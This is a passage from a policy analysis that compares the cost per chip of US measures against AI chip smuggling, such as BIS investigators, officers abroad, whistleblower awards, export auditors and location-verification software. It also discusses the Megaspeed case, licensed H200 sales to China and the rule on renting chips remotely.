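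Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states matter more. If their buyers disliked American tracking enough to choose Chinese chips, the United States would lose sales and know less about who had advanced computing power. To address this, the July 2025 draft would have the Secretary assess foreign competitors every year and, in some circumstances, allow the Secretary to waive the requirements if foreign chips had undermined the law's purpose. Buyers could also choose audits instead of software. These protections are useful, but Nvidia might ask for a waiver as soon as a competitor won a large order.

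An opponent with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location, according to a Tech Times report cited by Voltgrid News. Burga replies that this would be difficult for thousands of chips at once, because the smuggler would have to defeat each chip's security, and that taking chips offline would attract attention. Both may be right, since a Chinese state laboratory might succeed, but a broker who hopes to make $10,000 on each chip probably couldn't justify spending months on each server. IAPS argues more generally that verification can be worthwhile even if some people evade it, as long as evading it is expensive.

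Chipmakers should assume that somebody will eventually fake a chip's location replies. They can limit the damage by paying outside researchers to find weaknesses, fixing those weaknesses with updates, and checking a few sites in person even when all the replies look normal. Trusting fake replies would be worse than knowing the system has a gap, because BIS might rely on those replies to approve larger shipments.

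Sellers also worry about delay. Rudometkin called the new US export rules "another hurdle" and said that honest customers in Malaysia, who had already passed background checks, now faced additional compliance requirements. That burden comes from the November licensing rule rather than from location software, which a data centre can install with its other monitoring tools. But the Act would add to the burden if BIS was slow to decide which methods it accepted, because the requirement applies before a chip leaves the country and exporters might have to hold back shipments. BIS could avoid this by approving Nvidia's existing tool, or something like it, well before the deadline.

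Perlo's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026) reports that a group of companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the Act in a letter in June 2026. These companies know the practical problems well, but they might also sell more of their services if the bill passed. The same is true of GeoComply, a location technology company that argues for timing-based checks in ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. Shipment trackers could be particularly useful because they can follow a crate while the chips inside have no power. A seller could track the crate to the data centre, then require the chips to start replying to location checks within a few days of delivery.

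## Comparing the measures per dollar

Nearly every measure has supporters who call it cost-effective, but they usually compare its cost with something other than the number of chips it would keep from smugglers. The measures are also hard to assess separately, because a tip or a chip's failure to respond achieves little until an investigator follows it up.

### What supporters claim

Dorsey (2025) makes the boldest claim for BIS's budget. *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, calls the proposed increase "one of the most cost-effective national security investments America could make". Its evidence is that in fiscal 2023 BIS processed licence applications worth $220.5 billion, over 1,000 times the agency's budget. This ratio doesn't measure how well BIS stops smuggling, because smugglers don't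 apply for licences. It would double if honest companies applied to export twice as much, even if BIS stopped no more smuggled chips.

Other supporters compare BIS's funding with defence spending. In 2024 the Foundation for American Innovation pointed out that raising BIS's budget from $191 million to $223 million would cost about a quarter as much as one F-35 fighter. CSIS called its proposal for $44.6 million a year "one of the best opportunities available anywhere in U.S. national security", because the United States was spending tens of billions to help Ukraine destroy Russian weapons that often contained American parts. These comparisons show that the sums are small, but they don't measure how much smuggling the money would prevent.

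The Foundation for American Innovation also mentions a proposal to charge exporters for some licence applications. BIS receives about 40,000 a year, so an average fee of $800 would raise the whole $32 million. This would shift the full cost from the public to exporters without changing the total.

BIS bases its own argument for cost-effectiveness on revenue. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) told Congress that his enforcement unit received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in penalties, $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. That is $3.20 for every dollar spent. Excluding restitution, which normally goes to victims, and the $49 million in penalties that BIS suspended, the return is about $2.60. Both figures include cases unrelated to chips.

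A June 2025 Lawfare article supporting whistleblower awards argues that a programme would need no increase in BIS's budget and would probably pay for itself. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* notes that one penalty in a $100 million smuggling case could exceed BIS's 2025 budget. For that to happen, the fine would have to be the maximum and be paid in full.

In a piece published by rebuilding.tech, Burga claims that conditional licences need no new public money. That claim relies partly on technical help from the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose engineers also cost money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a separate bill letting BIS hire up to 25 experts would cost about $10 million a year. At that rate, five experts to assess chip security would cost a modest $2 million a year.

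### No published ranking

No published study seems to rank enforcement spending against hardware rules by the smuggling each would prevent. The closest, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The scale measures whether engineers could build each mechanism but not what it would cost, and the list doesn't include inspectors or informants.

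IAPS chose the methods in its July 2026 guide partly for their cost-effectiveness, and favoured those that don't need many more government staff. It didn't calculate a cost per chip. An amendment that Representative Huizenga submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would have the Commerce Department analyse the costs of chip security mechanisms and recommend a cost-effective set. That study would compare the mechanisms with each other, but not with hiring more agents.

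The table below brings together the estimates from earlier sections. The last three rows assume a million chips.

| Measure | Public cost | Total cost | Time to first effect | What it detects | What makes the cost grow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers abroad | $650,000 a year each | About the same | About a year | Missing servers at the sites they visit | More sites | Records of past checks, but not of smuggling prevented |
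| Investigators | $470,000 a year each, plus prosecutors | Also companies' legal fees | Months to five years | The people behind a shipment | More cases | Court cases, mostly recent |
| Analysis software | $25m a year for five years | About the same | Perhaps one to two years | Suspicious buyers in trade records | More data, but slowly | A forecast based on other agencies |
| Whistleblower awards | $11m a year before awards and fines | Also companies' compliance costs | Tips within a year, fines after four or five | What insiders know | More tips | Good studies of finance and health care, none of export controls |
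| Export auditors | $3m–$7m a year | $5m–$9m a year for large data centres, far more for small ones | Perhaps a year | Missing servers, mainly at large sites | More sites | Calculations, but no trial |
| Location software | $2m a year, plus investigations | $20m a year, plus investigations | About December 2027, if the Act becomes law | Chips that move far away or stop replying | More sites | Small tests with cooperative owners |
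| New security hardware | Unknown | Perhaps $165m a year | End of 2029 or later | Movement and tampering | More chips | Few prototypes |

Estimates for location software vary mainly because they cover different costs. In 2024, IAPS estimated that setting up the software and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million. CSIS estimates under $1 million for a firmware update, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers. The $20 million in the table also covers buyers' paperwork and BIS's staff.

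The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the Chip Security Act is even narrower, because it doesn't treat licence conditions as a cost that the Act imposes on companies. It found that the private cost was below a legal threshold of $214 million a year, but it counted only the cost of answering BIS's requests for information. For the government's cost, it assumed ten employees at $240,000 each, so the cost per employee is about half that of an enforcement post.

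### Leads and the people to pursue them

BIS can investigate a lead only if an agent has time for it. If it receives *L* credible leads a year and has enough agents to pursue *C* of them, then

cases = the smaller of *L* and *C*

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose BIS receives 200 credible leads about chips each year and can pursue 80. Another 100 tips or location alerts would raise the number of leads to 300, but BIS could still pursue only 80. Adding one agent, who can handle about five cases a year, would raise the number of cases to 85, at $94,000 per additional case.

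If BIS received only 60 leads, it would pursue all of them and have time for 20 more. Another agent would then add no cases, while 100 tips would raise the number of cases to 80. After that, BIS would be short of agents again, so the next 100 tips would add none.

More leads can still help an overloaded agency if they are better than the ones it has. Suppose 20% of ordinary leads and 40% of tips from insiders involve smuggling. By pursuing 80 tips instead of 80 ordinary leads, BIS would uncover 32 smuggling operations instead of 16, with the same agents.

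Tips can also shorten cases. An average case takes about ten weeks of an agent's time, so 80 cases take 800 weeks. If each tip included the warehouse's location and so halved the work, agents could pursue all 100 tips in 500 weeks and use the other 300 weeks for 30 ordinary leads. They would complete 130 cases instead of 80. But if the tips were worthless, reading 100 of them at eight hours each would take about 20 weeks, enough for two ordinary cases.

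BIS appears to have more leads than it can pursue. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". According to BIS's 2026 budget request, each agent had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, or 6,750 in total for 150 agents. If BIS hired all 290 agents in its 2027 request, each agent would still have about 15 cases and leads, compared with 6 to 10 cases per agent at the FBI and Homeland Security.

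Both documents are requests for money, which is a reason to emphasise the backlog. They also cover everything BIS controls, and a backlog of cases about machine parts doesn't prove there is one for chips. But CSIS, which had no budget of its own at stake, described a similar backlog.

BIS seems to be short of good leads about chips. The New Jersey seizure and the TSMC case both depended on information from outsiders. The most realistic version of the model therefore has 200 leads, many of them poor, and 80 cases. BIS would benefit from more agents and from tips or alerts that were clearly better than its existing leads, but much less from a large number of vague ones.

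### A cost per chip

A rough calculation can show how much the ranking depends on its assumptions. Suppose that a million chips are abroad and that smugglers would divert 100,000 of them in a year. Each measure has a low, middle and high estimate of how many of those chips it would keep back:

- **Officers abroad:** Seven officers make 840 visits a year, mostly to large sites, and cut diversion by 1%, 4% or 10%.
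- **Export auditors:** Private firms make the same visits with the same effect, and ten BIS employees supervise them.
- **Investigators:** They spend ten person-years on a case like Operation Gatekeeper. In the low estimate, buyers replace half of the seized chips. In the high estimate, the arrests also delay other shipments by three months.
- **Whistleblower awards:** They cut diversion by 1%, 3% or 12%. The high figure is the bottom of the range that Berger and Lee found for accounting fraud, and the middle one applies it to only a quarter of the chips.
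- **Location software:** It cuts diversion by 2%, 10% or 30%, and leads to 50 investigations a year at $90,000 each.

| Measure | Public cost a year | Total cost a year | Chips kept back (low / middle / high) | Public cost per chip (low / middle / high) | Total cost per chip (middle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location software | $6.7m | $24m | 2,000 / 10,000 / 30,000 | $3,400 / $670 / $220 | $2,400 |
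| Officers abroad | $4.6m | $4.6m | 1,000 / 4,000 / 10,000 | $4,600 / $1,150 / $460 | $1,150 |
| Export auditors | $4.7m | $7.2m | 1,000 / 4,000 / 10,000 | $4,700 / $1,200 / $470 | $1,800 |
| Investigators | $4.7m | $4.7m | 870 / 1,750 / 4,350 | $5,400 / $2,700 / $1,100 | $2,700 |
| Whistleblower awards | $11m | $11m | 1,000 / 3,000 / 12,000 | $11,000 / $3,700 / $920 | $3,700 |

The percentages for visits and location software are guesses, and the figures for investigators come from one successful case. The totals leave out companies' legal and compliance costs for investigations and awards, which nobody seems to have estimated. The ranges overlap so much that almost any order is possible. Whistleblower awards rank last on the middle estimates, but awards that work well ($920) would be cheaper than location software that works badly ($3,400).

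The number of smuggled chips can also change the ranking. If 280,000 are smuggled a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and the percentages and spending stay the same, awards would cost about $1,300 per chip and move ahead of investigators. Investigators would still cost $2,700 per chip, because the number of chips in one case doesn't depend on how many others are being smuggled.

### What reverses the order

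**Private costs.** In the middle estimates, location software has the lowest public cost per chip, at $670. Including what chipmakers and buyers spend raises its cost to $2,400, which is more than officers or auditors cost. Congress might therefore prefer location software, while a customer who had to pay for it would prefer officers or auditors.

If tips lead to $40 million in fines a year and BIS collects all of it, the whistleblower programme has the $17 million surplus calculated earlier. If BIS collects 10%, the programme loses $8.2 million. It breaks even at about 40%, so whether it pays for itself depends heavily on whether the violators are manufacturers or shell companies.

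If new investigators are half as effective in their first year as they are later, they would cost about $3,600 per chip over two years and $2,800 over ten. Location software would cost $27 million and keep back no chips in its first year, while BIS wrote the rules. Its total cost would be about $5,100 per chip over two years but $2,700 over ten, slightly less than investigators.

Time matters even more for new hardware. If it added $165 to the price of each of a million chips a year and eventually prevented 80% of diversion, it would cost about $2,100 per diversion prevented, less than the total cost of location software. But Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which counts how much computing a chip does, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough, so it might achieve almost nothing within five years.

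**Growing exports.** In 2023 CNAS (2023) cited a forecast that the market for AI chips would grow by about 30% a year, and a year later the Foundation for American Innovation cited one that the number of controlled chips for export would more than triple in three years. At those rates, a tenfold increase would take six to nine years. The effect on costs depends on where the chips go:

| Total cost per chip kept back (middle estimate) | Officers abroad | Export auditors | Location software |
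|---|---|---|---|
| One million chips | $1,150 | $1,800 | $2,400 |
| Ten million chips, at ten times as many sites | $1,150 | $740 | $1,700 |
| Ten million chips, at the same number of sites | $115 | $180 | $240 |

This assumes that smugglers would still divert a tenth of the chips and that each measure would still stop the same percentage of diversion. If the number of sites grows, auditors become cheaper than officers because BIS needs few additional staff to supervise them. If the sites get bigger instead, the ranking stays the same but every measure gets cheaper, because an officer can visit a building with 10,000 chips in about the same time as one with 1,000.

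The public cost of location software, $670 per chip, is based on 5% of 10,000 sites raising a false or unexplained alert each year. If 20% did, BIS would need about 13 more staff to resolve the alerts, and the public cost would rise to $1,300 per chip, more than the cost of officers. The rate could easily be that high. CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing signal isn't reliable evidence of diversion.

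Better leads could also make whistleblower awards cheaper per chip than ordinary investigations, even if the awards deterred no additional smugglers. If whistleblowers' documents halved the cost of each investigation, the programme's cost would fall from $11 million to about $6.6 million, or $2,200 per chip.

### When measures overlap

The table treats each measure as if BIS used it alone. If three measures each cut diversion by 10%, adding them up gives a 30% reduction. If each stops 10% of whatever the others miss, the true figure is

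1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 27%

If all three measures detect the same smugglers, their combined detection rate could be as low as 10%. Officers and auditors probably detect many of the same smugglers, because both count servers and spend most of their time at large sites. If Congress paid for both, it would therefore get less than twice the benefit of paying for one.

Other measures make each other more effective. Suppose smugglers have emptied 50 of 10,000 data centres. Officers making 840 random visits would expect to find about four of the 50. If location software flagged 500 sites, including all 50 emptied ones, officers could visit every flagged site and find all 50, with 340 visits to spare. In practice, they would find fewer, because some smugglers would fake replies to the software or move the chips before connecting them. But the software would make each visit far more likely to find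 an emptied site, and the visits would show which alerts were false.

IAPS recommends using the two measures this way, with location checks first and video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an operator could stage it or fake it with AI, so BIS should save its visits for the most suspicious sites. Burga similarly argues that BIS could investigate chips that stop replying and ignore those that keep replying.

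Some measures also work only in combination with others. CNAS (2025) recommends location verification, more careful customer checks by chip companies, and a requirement to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. Without that notification, BIS might learn that a chip had stopped responding but not know who owned it. Dividing the credit between the measures makes little sense here, because neither the alert nor the ownership record would have been enough on its own.

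### The next dollar

Agencies tend to write budget requests as if additional spending will work as well as past spending. Matt Axelrod, who used to run BIS's enforcement unit, said that "more agents means more investigations, which ultimately means more enforcement actions", according to Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Speaks to GIR About BIS Hiring Spree* (2026). That is probably true while BIS has a backlog, but the additional investigations may be less valuable than the existing ones.

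If 290 new agents each produced BIS's figure of $3.3 million in penalties per agent, annual penalties would rise by $957 million, almost three times the total for 2025. There is no sign that companies able to pay have committed enough large, uninvestigated violations to produce that increase.

Peters says that BIS has concentrated on the cases most likely to deter others. If it has chosen well, the remaining cases are less important. According to CSIS, reporters found at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each, or about 3,000 chips per deal. If BIS broke up all eight and the next network moved only 300 chips at a time, a case requiring the same work would cost ten times as much per chip.

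*The Economics of Compute Export Controls* argues that enforcement costs grow faster than the size of the restriction, because smugglers respond by finding new routes. Higher prices in China would raise these costs further. Stopping the last 10% of diversion might then cost more than stopping the first 50%.

Additional funding could also achieve more per dollar than existing funding if it pushes BIS enforcement past the point where smuggling becomes unprofitable. Nobody knows how close BIS is to that point, so the safest places to add money are those with obvious enforcement gaps, such as Southeast Asia.

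### Smugglers nobody has caught

The estimates for officers and auditors assume that large sites supply most of the smuggled chips. That is true of the known cases, in which two operations make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. But the known cases may overrepresent large operations, because investigators and journalists are more likely to notice one $500 million operation than 500 operations worth $1 million each.

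Epoch AI's estimates from the two ends of the supply chain overlap substantially, so its total may be about right. But the overlap doesn't show that the unreported chips took the same routes as the reported ones. Epoch AI's database also leaves out attempts known to have failed, so it can't show which kinds of smuggling the authorities are good at stopping.

This uncertainty affects some measures much more than others. If visits by officers prevent 5% of the diversion from large sites, and those sites supply 80% of smuggled chips, the visits reduce overall smuggling by 4%, as in the middle estimate. If the sites supply only 30%, the reduction falls to 1.5% and the cost rises from $1,150 to about $3,100 per chip. Location software would then be cheaper, even counting private costs, provided that small buyers also had to use it. Awards would also do worse if most smugglers were too small to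 pay large fines.

### Enforcement first, or hardware?

CSIS argues for funding enforcement first. It says hardware rules "cannot replace intelligence-driven enforcement" and calls for more investigators, better data tools and closer work with countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS already has the legal authority for most of this, and investigators can pursue a smuggler whether the evidence comes from a bank record, an informant or a chip. Even when location software raises an alert, officials still have to seize the shipment.

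Shao (2026) makes a related criticism of the Chip Security Act, arguing that its ambiguous language and lack of enforcement mechanisms could make it fail while still harming American chipmakers. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to lead to penalties for very few additional people, which makes sense because the staff in its estimate would mostly write rules, process licences and prepare reports.

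The argument for hardware rules is that BIS can't hire people as fast as companies can sell chips. Its enforcement posts grew from 171 in 2013 to 299 in 2026, or about 4% a year. If chip sales grow by 30% a year and posts keep growing by 4%, chips sold per post will double about every three years. IAPS doubts that even a $450 million budget would fully close the gap, so it prefers methods that rely on private companies and existing technology.

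This is a strong argument against relying on staff alone, but it doesn't show that only hardware rules can keep up. Export auditing can also expand at importers' expense, and a few officers can cover many chips if most of those chips are in large data centres. Location software also needs staff, because each additional site can produce alerts that somebody has to resolve. It is most useful for checking thousands of small sites that no inspector would ever visit.

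The two approaches also compete little for public money. The Chip Security Act would cost the government about $2.2 million a year, just over 1% of the $179 million increase that BIS wants for enforcement in 2027, so funding both would add little to total spending. If Congress could afford only one at first, investigators would be the better choice, because they can start on the leads BIS already has, while alerts would just add to the backlog if nobody had time to follow them up.

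Hiring early would also help because BIS will need people trained to handle the first alerts by December 2027 if the location requirement takes effect then. Fifty investigations a year would occupy about ten agents. BIS could recruit them in 2027 and assign them to its existing chip leads until the alerts began.

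## Objections that apply to every enforcement measure

The costs per chip in the comparison rest on three assumptions: that officials act on what they learn, that a Chinese company that can't get a smuggled chip has to go without, and that going without holds the company back. Critics dispute all three, and if they are right, even a very cheap way of catching smugglers could be a waste of money.

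### When officials don't act on what they find

BIS noticed Megaspeed early. According to the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Commerce detected suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024. By the end of June 2025, BIS had inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

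BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. It listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time. All seven now need a licence for any item that US export rules cover, which BIS will normally refuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that diversion had taken place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and neither department has announced charges against the company itself.

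The events between the inspection and the listing are partly in dispute. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has testified to two House committees that he contacted BIS after learning that the Singaporean authorities had questioned Megaspeed's chief executive. He said he wanted to know what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information. He also said he didn't believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing (Mollman 2026, *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*).

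The dispute is about whether Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had approved the August 2025 contact. A Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia had told the investigators he had, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). But a Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorised it beforehand, and that when the investigators showed him the messages, he told them to carry on "strictly by the book".

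The most serious allegation is that Nvidia got the investigation stopped. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal cite reports that Commerce suspended it "following outreach from Nvidia". That wording gives the order of events but doesn't establish that the outreach caused the suspension. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) records a more innocent explanation, also from unnamed sources. In that account, BIS staff declined to meet Nvidia, and Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

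Such a pause is plausible, since two agencies that question the same witnesses can interfere with each other, but it doesn't explain why BIS left Megaspeed off the Entity List. Listing the company would hardly have alerted it, because agents had already interviewed its chief executive. A listing also requires much less evidence than a conviction.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says his department, the State Department and the Defense Department urged Commerce for months to blacklist Megaspeed. State and Defense have seats on the committee that decides, but Commerce chairs it and, Bessent said, "has the pen". Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that BIS should have listed the company when the investigation began. That would be too early as a general rule, since an investigation may start with one odd shipment. The June 2025 inspection was a more natural time to decide,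 although BIS hasn't published what its agents found.

Several congressional inquiries may settle some of this. The Republican chairs of three House committees asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to attend a closed briefing in early November. Wyden and Neal told Commerce to preserve its records on 12 November, and a week later two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, asked whether Nvidia had received nonpublic information about the case. They are concerned partly because of reports that Huang had a personal relationship with Megaspeed's chief executive, whom US officials reportedly suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China has denied that she is a spy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December.

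The Commerce Department says it enforces the rules aggressively, including against chip smugglers, and the 17 defendants in six chip cases are some evidence that it does. But even if it is willing to charge small brokers, it may hesitate to charge a large customer of the country's most valuable chipmaker. The two largest alleged schemes account for most of the known smuggling, so hesitation in either case would matter a great deal.

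If officials act on only half of the cases the comparison assumed, the cost per chip kept back would double for every measure that relies entirely on officials, and the order of those measures would stay the same. Officers abroad would cost $2,300 per chip instead of $1,150, and whistleblower awards would cost $7,400 instead of $3,700.

Measures that also inform manufacturers would lose less. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed it, so the delay probably let through fewer chips than its length suggests, although Nvidia's decision didn't bind other sellers. If half of the benefit of location software came from manufacturers refusing the next order, and officials acted on only half of the remaining cases, the software would block 7,500 chips instead of 10,000. Its total cost per chip would rise from $2,400 to $3,200. Export auditors who reported only to BIS would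 cost $3,600 per chip, making them more expensive than the software, although they were cheaper on the original estimates. The auditors could recover most of the lost benefit by also sending their reports to the manufacturer.

Inaction in Washington can also make officers abroad less effective, because they depend on local police. Singapore asked for American help with its own Megaspeed inquiry in September 2025, and its government says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. A government that gets little help with its own case has less reason to arrange inspections for BIS.

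Congress could reduce the problem at little cost by giving the Entity List committee a deadline, perhaps 90 days after an unfavourable or unverified check, and requiring it to report the reasons for its decision to Congress in confidence. BIS completes about 1,440 checks a year and about a quarter are unfavourable or unverified, so the committee would have to make around 360 decisions a year. Limiting the deadline to cases involving advanced chips would make that number much smaller. A deadline wouldn't stop a determined official from voting no, but it would put the decision on record while there was still time to change it.

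Some of the other proposals could do harm. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is in line to oversee the Commerce Department's funding from January, said he was prepared to withhold money from the department. Unless Congress protected BIS's enforcement budget, this would hurt the investigators who found Megaspeed.

### Chips that BIS lets China buy

Some BIS staff try to keep chips out of China while others approve their sale. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, and in January BIS began considering applications case by case. A chip qualifies if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power used in the export rules, is below 21,000 (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 and AMD's competing MI325X both qualify.

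The seller also has to show that the exports won't reduce the supply to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. The chips come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before going to China, and the US government collects a 25% tariff when they enter.

In November 2026 Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Nvidia's share included 75,000 each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and 43,000 for Baidu, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000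 AI Chips for China* (2026).

In about six months, BIS approved roughly three times as many chips as smugglers are thought to have moved in all of 2025. The approvals exceed the top of Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggled chips. The gap is smaller in computing power, because the smuggled chips included newer models. If each approved chip counts as one H100, the approvals come to about 1.8 times the computing power smuggled in 2025.

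| | Number of chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to sell to China | 3.4 million | House committee |
| Approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | more than 879,000 | House committee |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | Two unnamed people, via Reuters |
| Smuggled in 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | Epoch AI's median and range |
| Licensed Nvidia sales, quarter to 25 October 2026 | about 80,000 | $2.4 billion at an assumed $30,000 a chip |

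However, BIS's tables mark these transactions "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 each. Even if all ten buyers Washington has approved had received that many, the total would be about 100,000, well below the estimate for smuggling in 2025.

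The main obstacle to large-scale imports of Nvidia's chips is now the Chinese government. It has withheld approval because it wants China to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese technology companies want the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China but didn't explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

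The Hong Kong figure may be too high. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Sales in earlier quarters could account for some of the difference, but Kessler's description of exports before mid-July suggests there were few. If the figure is right, though, a decision in Beijing could release more chips in a few weeks than smugglers moved in two years.

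Supporters of enforcement can reply that a licensed sale has a known buyer, a known quantity and conditions, and that BIS can refuse the next one. Smuggled chips may go to a weapons laboratory that no official would approve. The records weaken this reply somewhat. The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. The committee also says that Nvidia asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales. Wyden and Neal, citing the New York Times, say that some approved buyers had no physical presence at their listed addresses.

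A better reply is that the licences cover only some chips. Nvidia's main Blackwell chips for data centres are too powerful to qualify, so a Chinese company that wants them still has to smuggle or rent them.

Legal sales lower the value of every measure by about the same proportion. If a third of the buyers who lost a smuggled chip bought a licensed one instead, each measure would keep a third fewer chips from buyers, and its cost per chip would rise by 50%, to about $1,700 for officers abroad and about $5,600 for awards.

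But the licences could also change which measures work best. If Chinese companies can buy H200s legally, smugglers will concentrate on Blackwell chips. This favours location software, because Blackwell chips are the ones that Nvidia's signed checks already support. Investigators, however, can no longer assume that an H200 in China is there illegally, and have to trace its serial number to find out whether it came from a licensed sale.

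Licensed sales should also make smuggling less profitable, but there is little sign of that yet. By late October, a mainland quote for a server with eight H200s was about three times its level a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Suppose the earlier quote was 30% above the price abroad, and the price abroad hasn't changed. The smuggler's margin would have risen from 30% to 290%. Even if smugglers who were caught lost the goods and paid a fine of twice their value, the authorities would have to catch 49% of shipments to make smuggling unprofitable, up from 9% a year earlier.

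This was a single price quote, not a confirmed sale, and prices may have risen outside China too. Still, it suggests that deterrence has become much harder while the licensed chips remain in Hong Kong. Seizing a shipment keeps the chips from the buyer however high the margin, so measures that lead to early seizures would lose less of their effectiveness than those that mainly deter smugglers.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

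A Chinese company can also use a chip without importing it, for example by renting time on a server in Malaysia. This was generally legal until November 2026. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A company that wants to train a commercial AI model but fails to buy 2,000 smuggled chips can rent 2,000 from a cloud company and train the same model. Renting does have limits. A military laboratory may be unwilling to send secret data to a foreign data centre, and the cloud company can cut off a tenant in minutes, whereas a smuggled chip may work for years.

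The new rule applies to the export of the chips, not to the rental itself. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which covers an earlier rule, equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. On that basis, the threshold is about 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers, which would cost around $25 million.

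Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the same rule introduced the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries because Lutnick determined they had a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is accepting comments on the rule, so some details may change.

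Chip exporters and data centres now have to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. This is harder than finding out where a server is. A tenant may be a Singapore company owned by a Cayman Islands company owned by someone in Shenzhen. Tenants can also change every month while the servers stay where they are.

The rule has at least two loopholes. If BIS counts each data centre separately, a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of ten data centres and have 7,000 chips without reaching the threshold at any of them. A data centre could also install its chips in March and rent them to a Chinese company in June. If the exporter had no reason to expect this in March, the sale would have been lawful, and the rental may not involve any new export.

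BIS would probably have to argue that the exporter was aware of a high probability of a Chinese tenant, and as of 2024 it had never brought a case of that kind. An early case against an exporter that ignored an obvious Chinese tenant would probably improve compliance more than additional guidance would.

Licensing will need more staff as well. If the rule adds 2,000 applications a year to the 40,000 that BIS already gets, a 5% increase, and each takes 20 hours because reviewers have to check who owns the tenants, BIS would need about 22 more people. At $240,000 each, the Congressional Budget Office's figure for staff under the Chip Security Act, they would cost $5.3 million a year. BIS gained only one licensing post between 2013 and 2024, so the work could easily fall on people who would otherwise help with enforcement.

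The rule's unusual origin may also matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Other departments can evidently push BIS to act when it is slow, but BIS staff still have to enforce a complicated rule they did not design.

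The objection that buyers can rent chips rather than smuggle them changes the ranking of the measures most, because some measures can't detect renting at all. Location checks don't show who is using a chip, and an officer who counts servers will find them all present even if they are rented out. If half of the buyers who lost a smuggled chip rented one instead, these measures would deny buyers half as much computing power for the same money.

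People who work at the data centre are better placed to detect illegal renting. Sales staff know who signed the contract, engineers know who asks for help, and accountants know who pays. If whistleblower awards exposed as much illegal renting as smuggling, they would block the equivalent of 6,000 chips instead of 3,000. Their cost per chip would fall from $3,700 to about $1,800, which is less than the total cost of location software, at $2,400.

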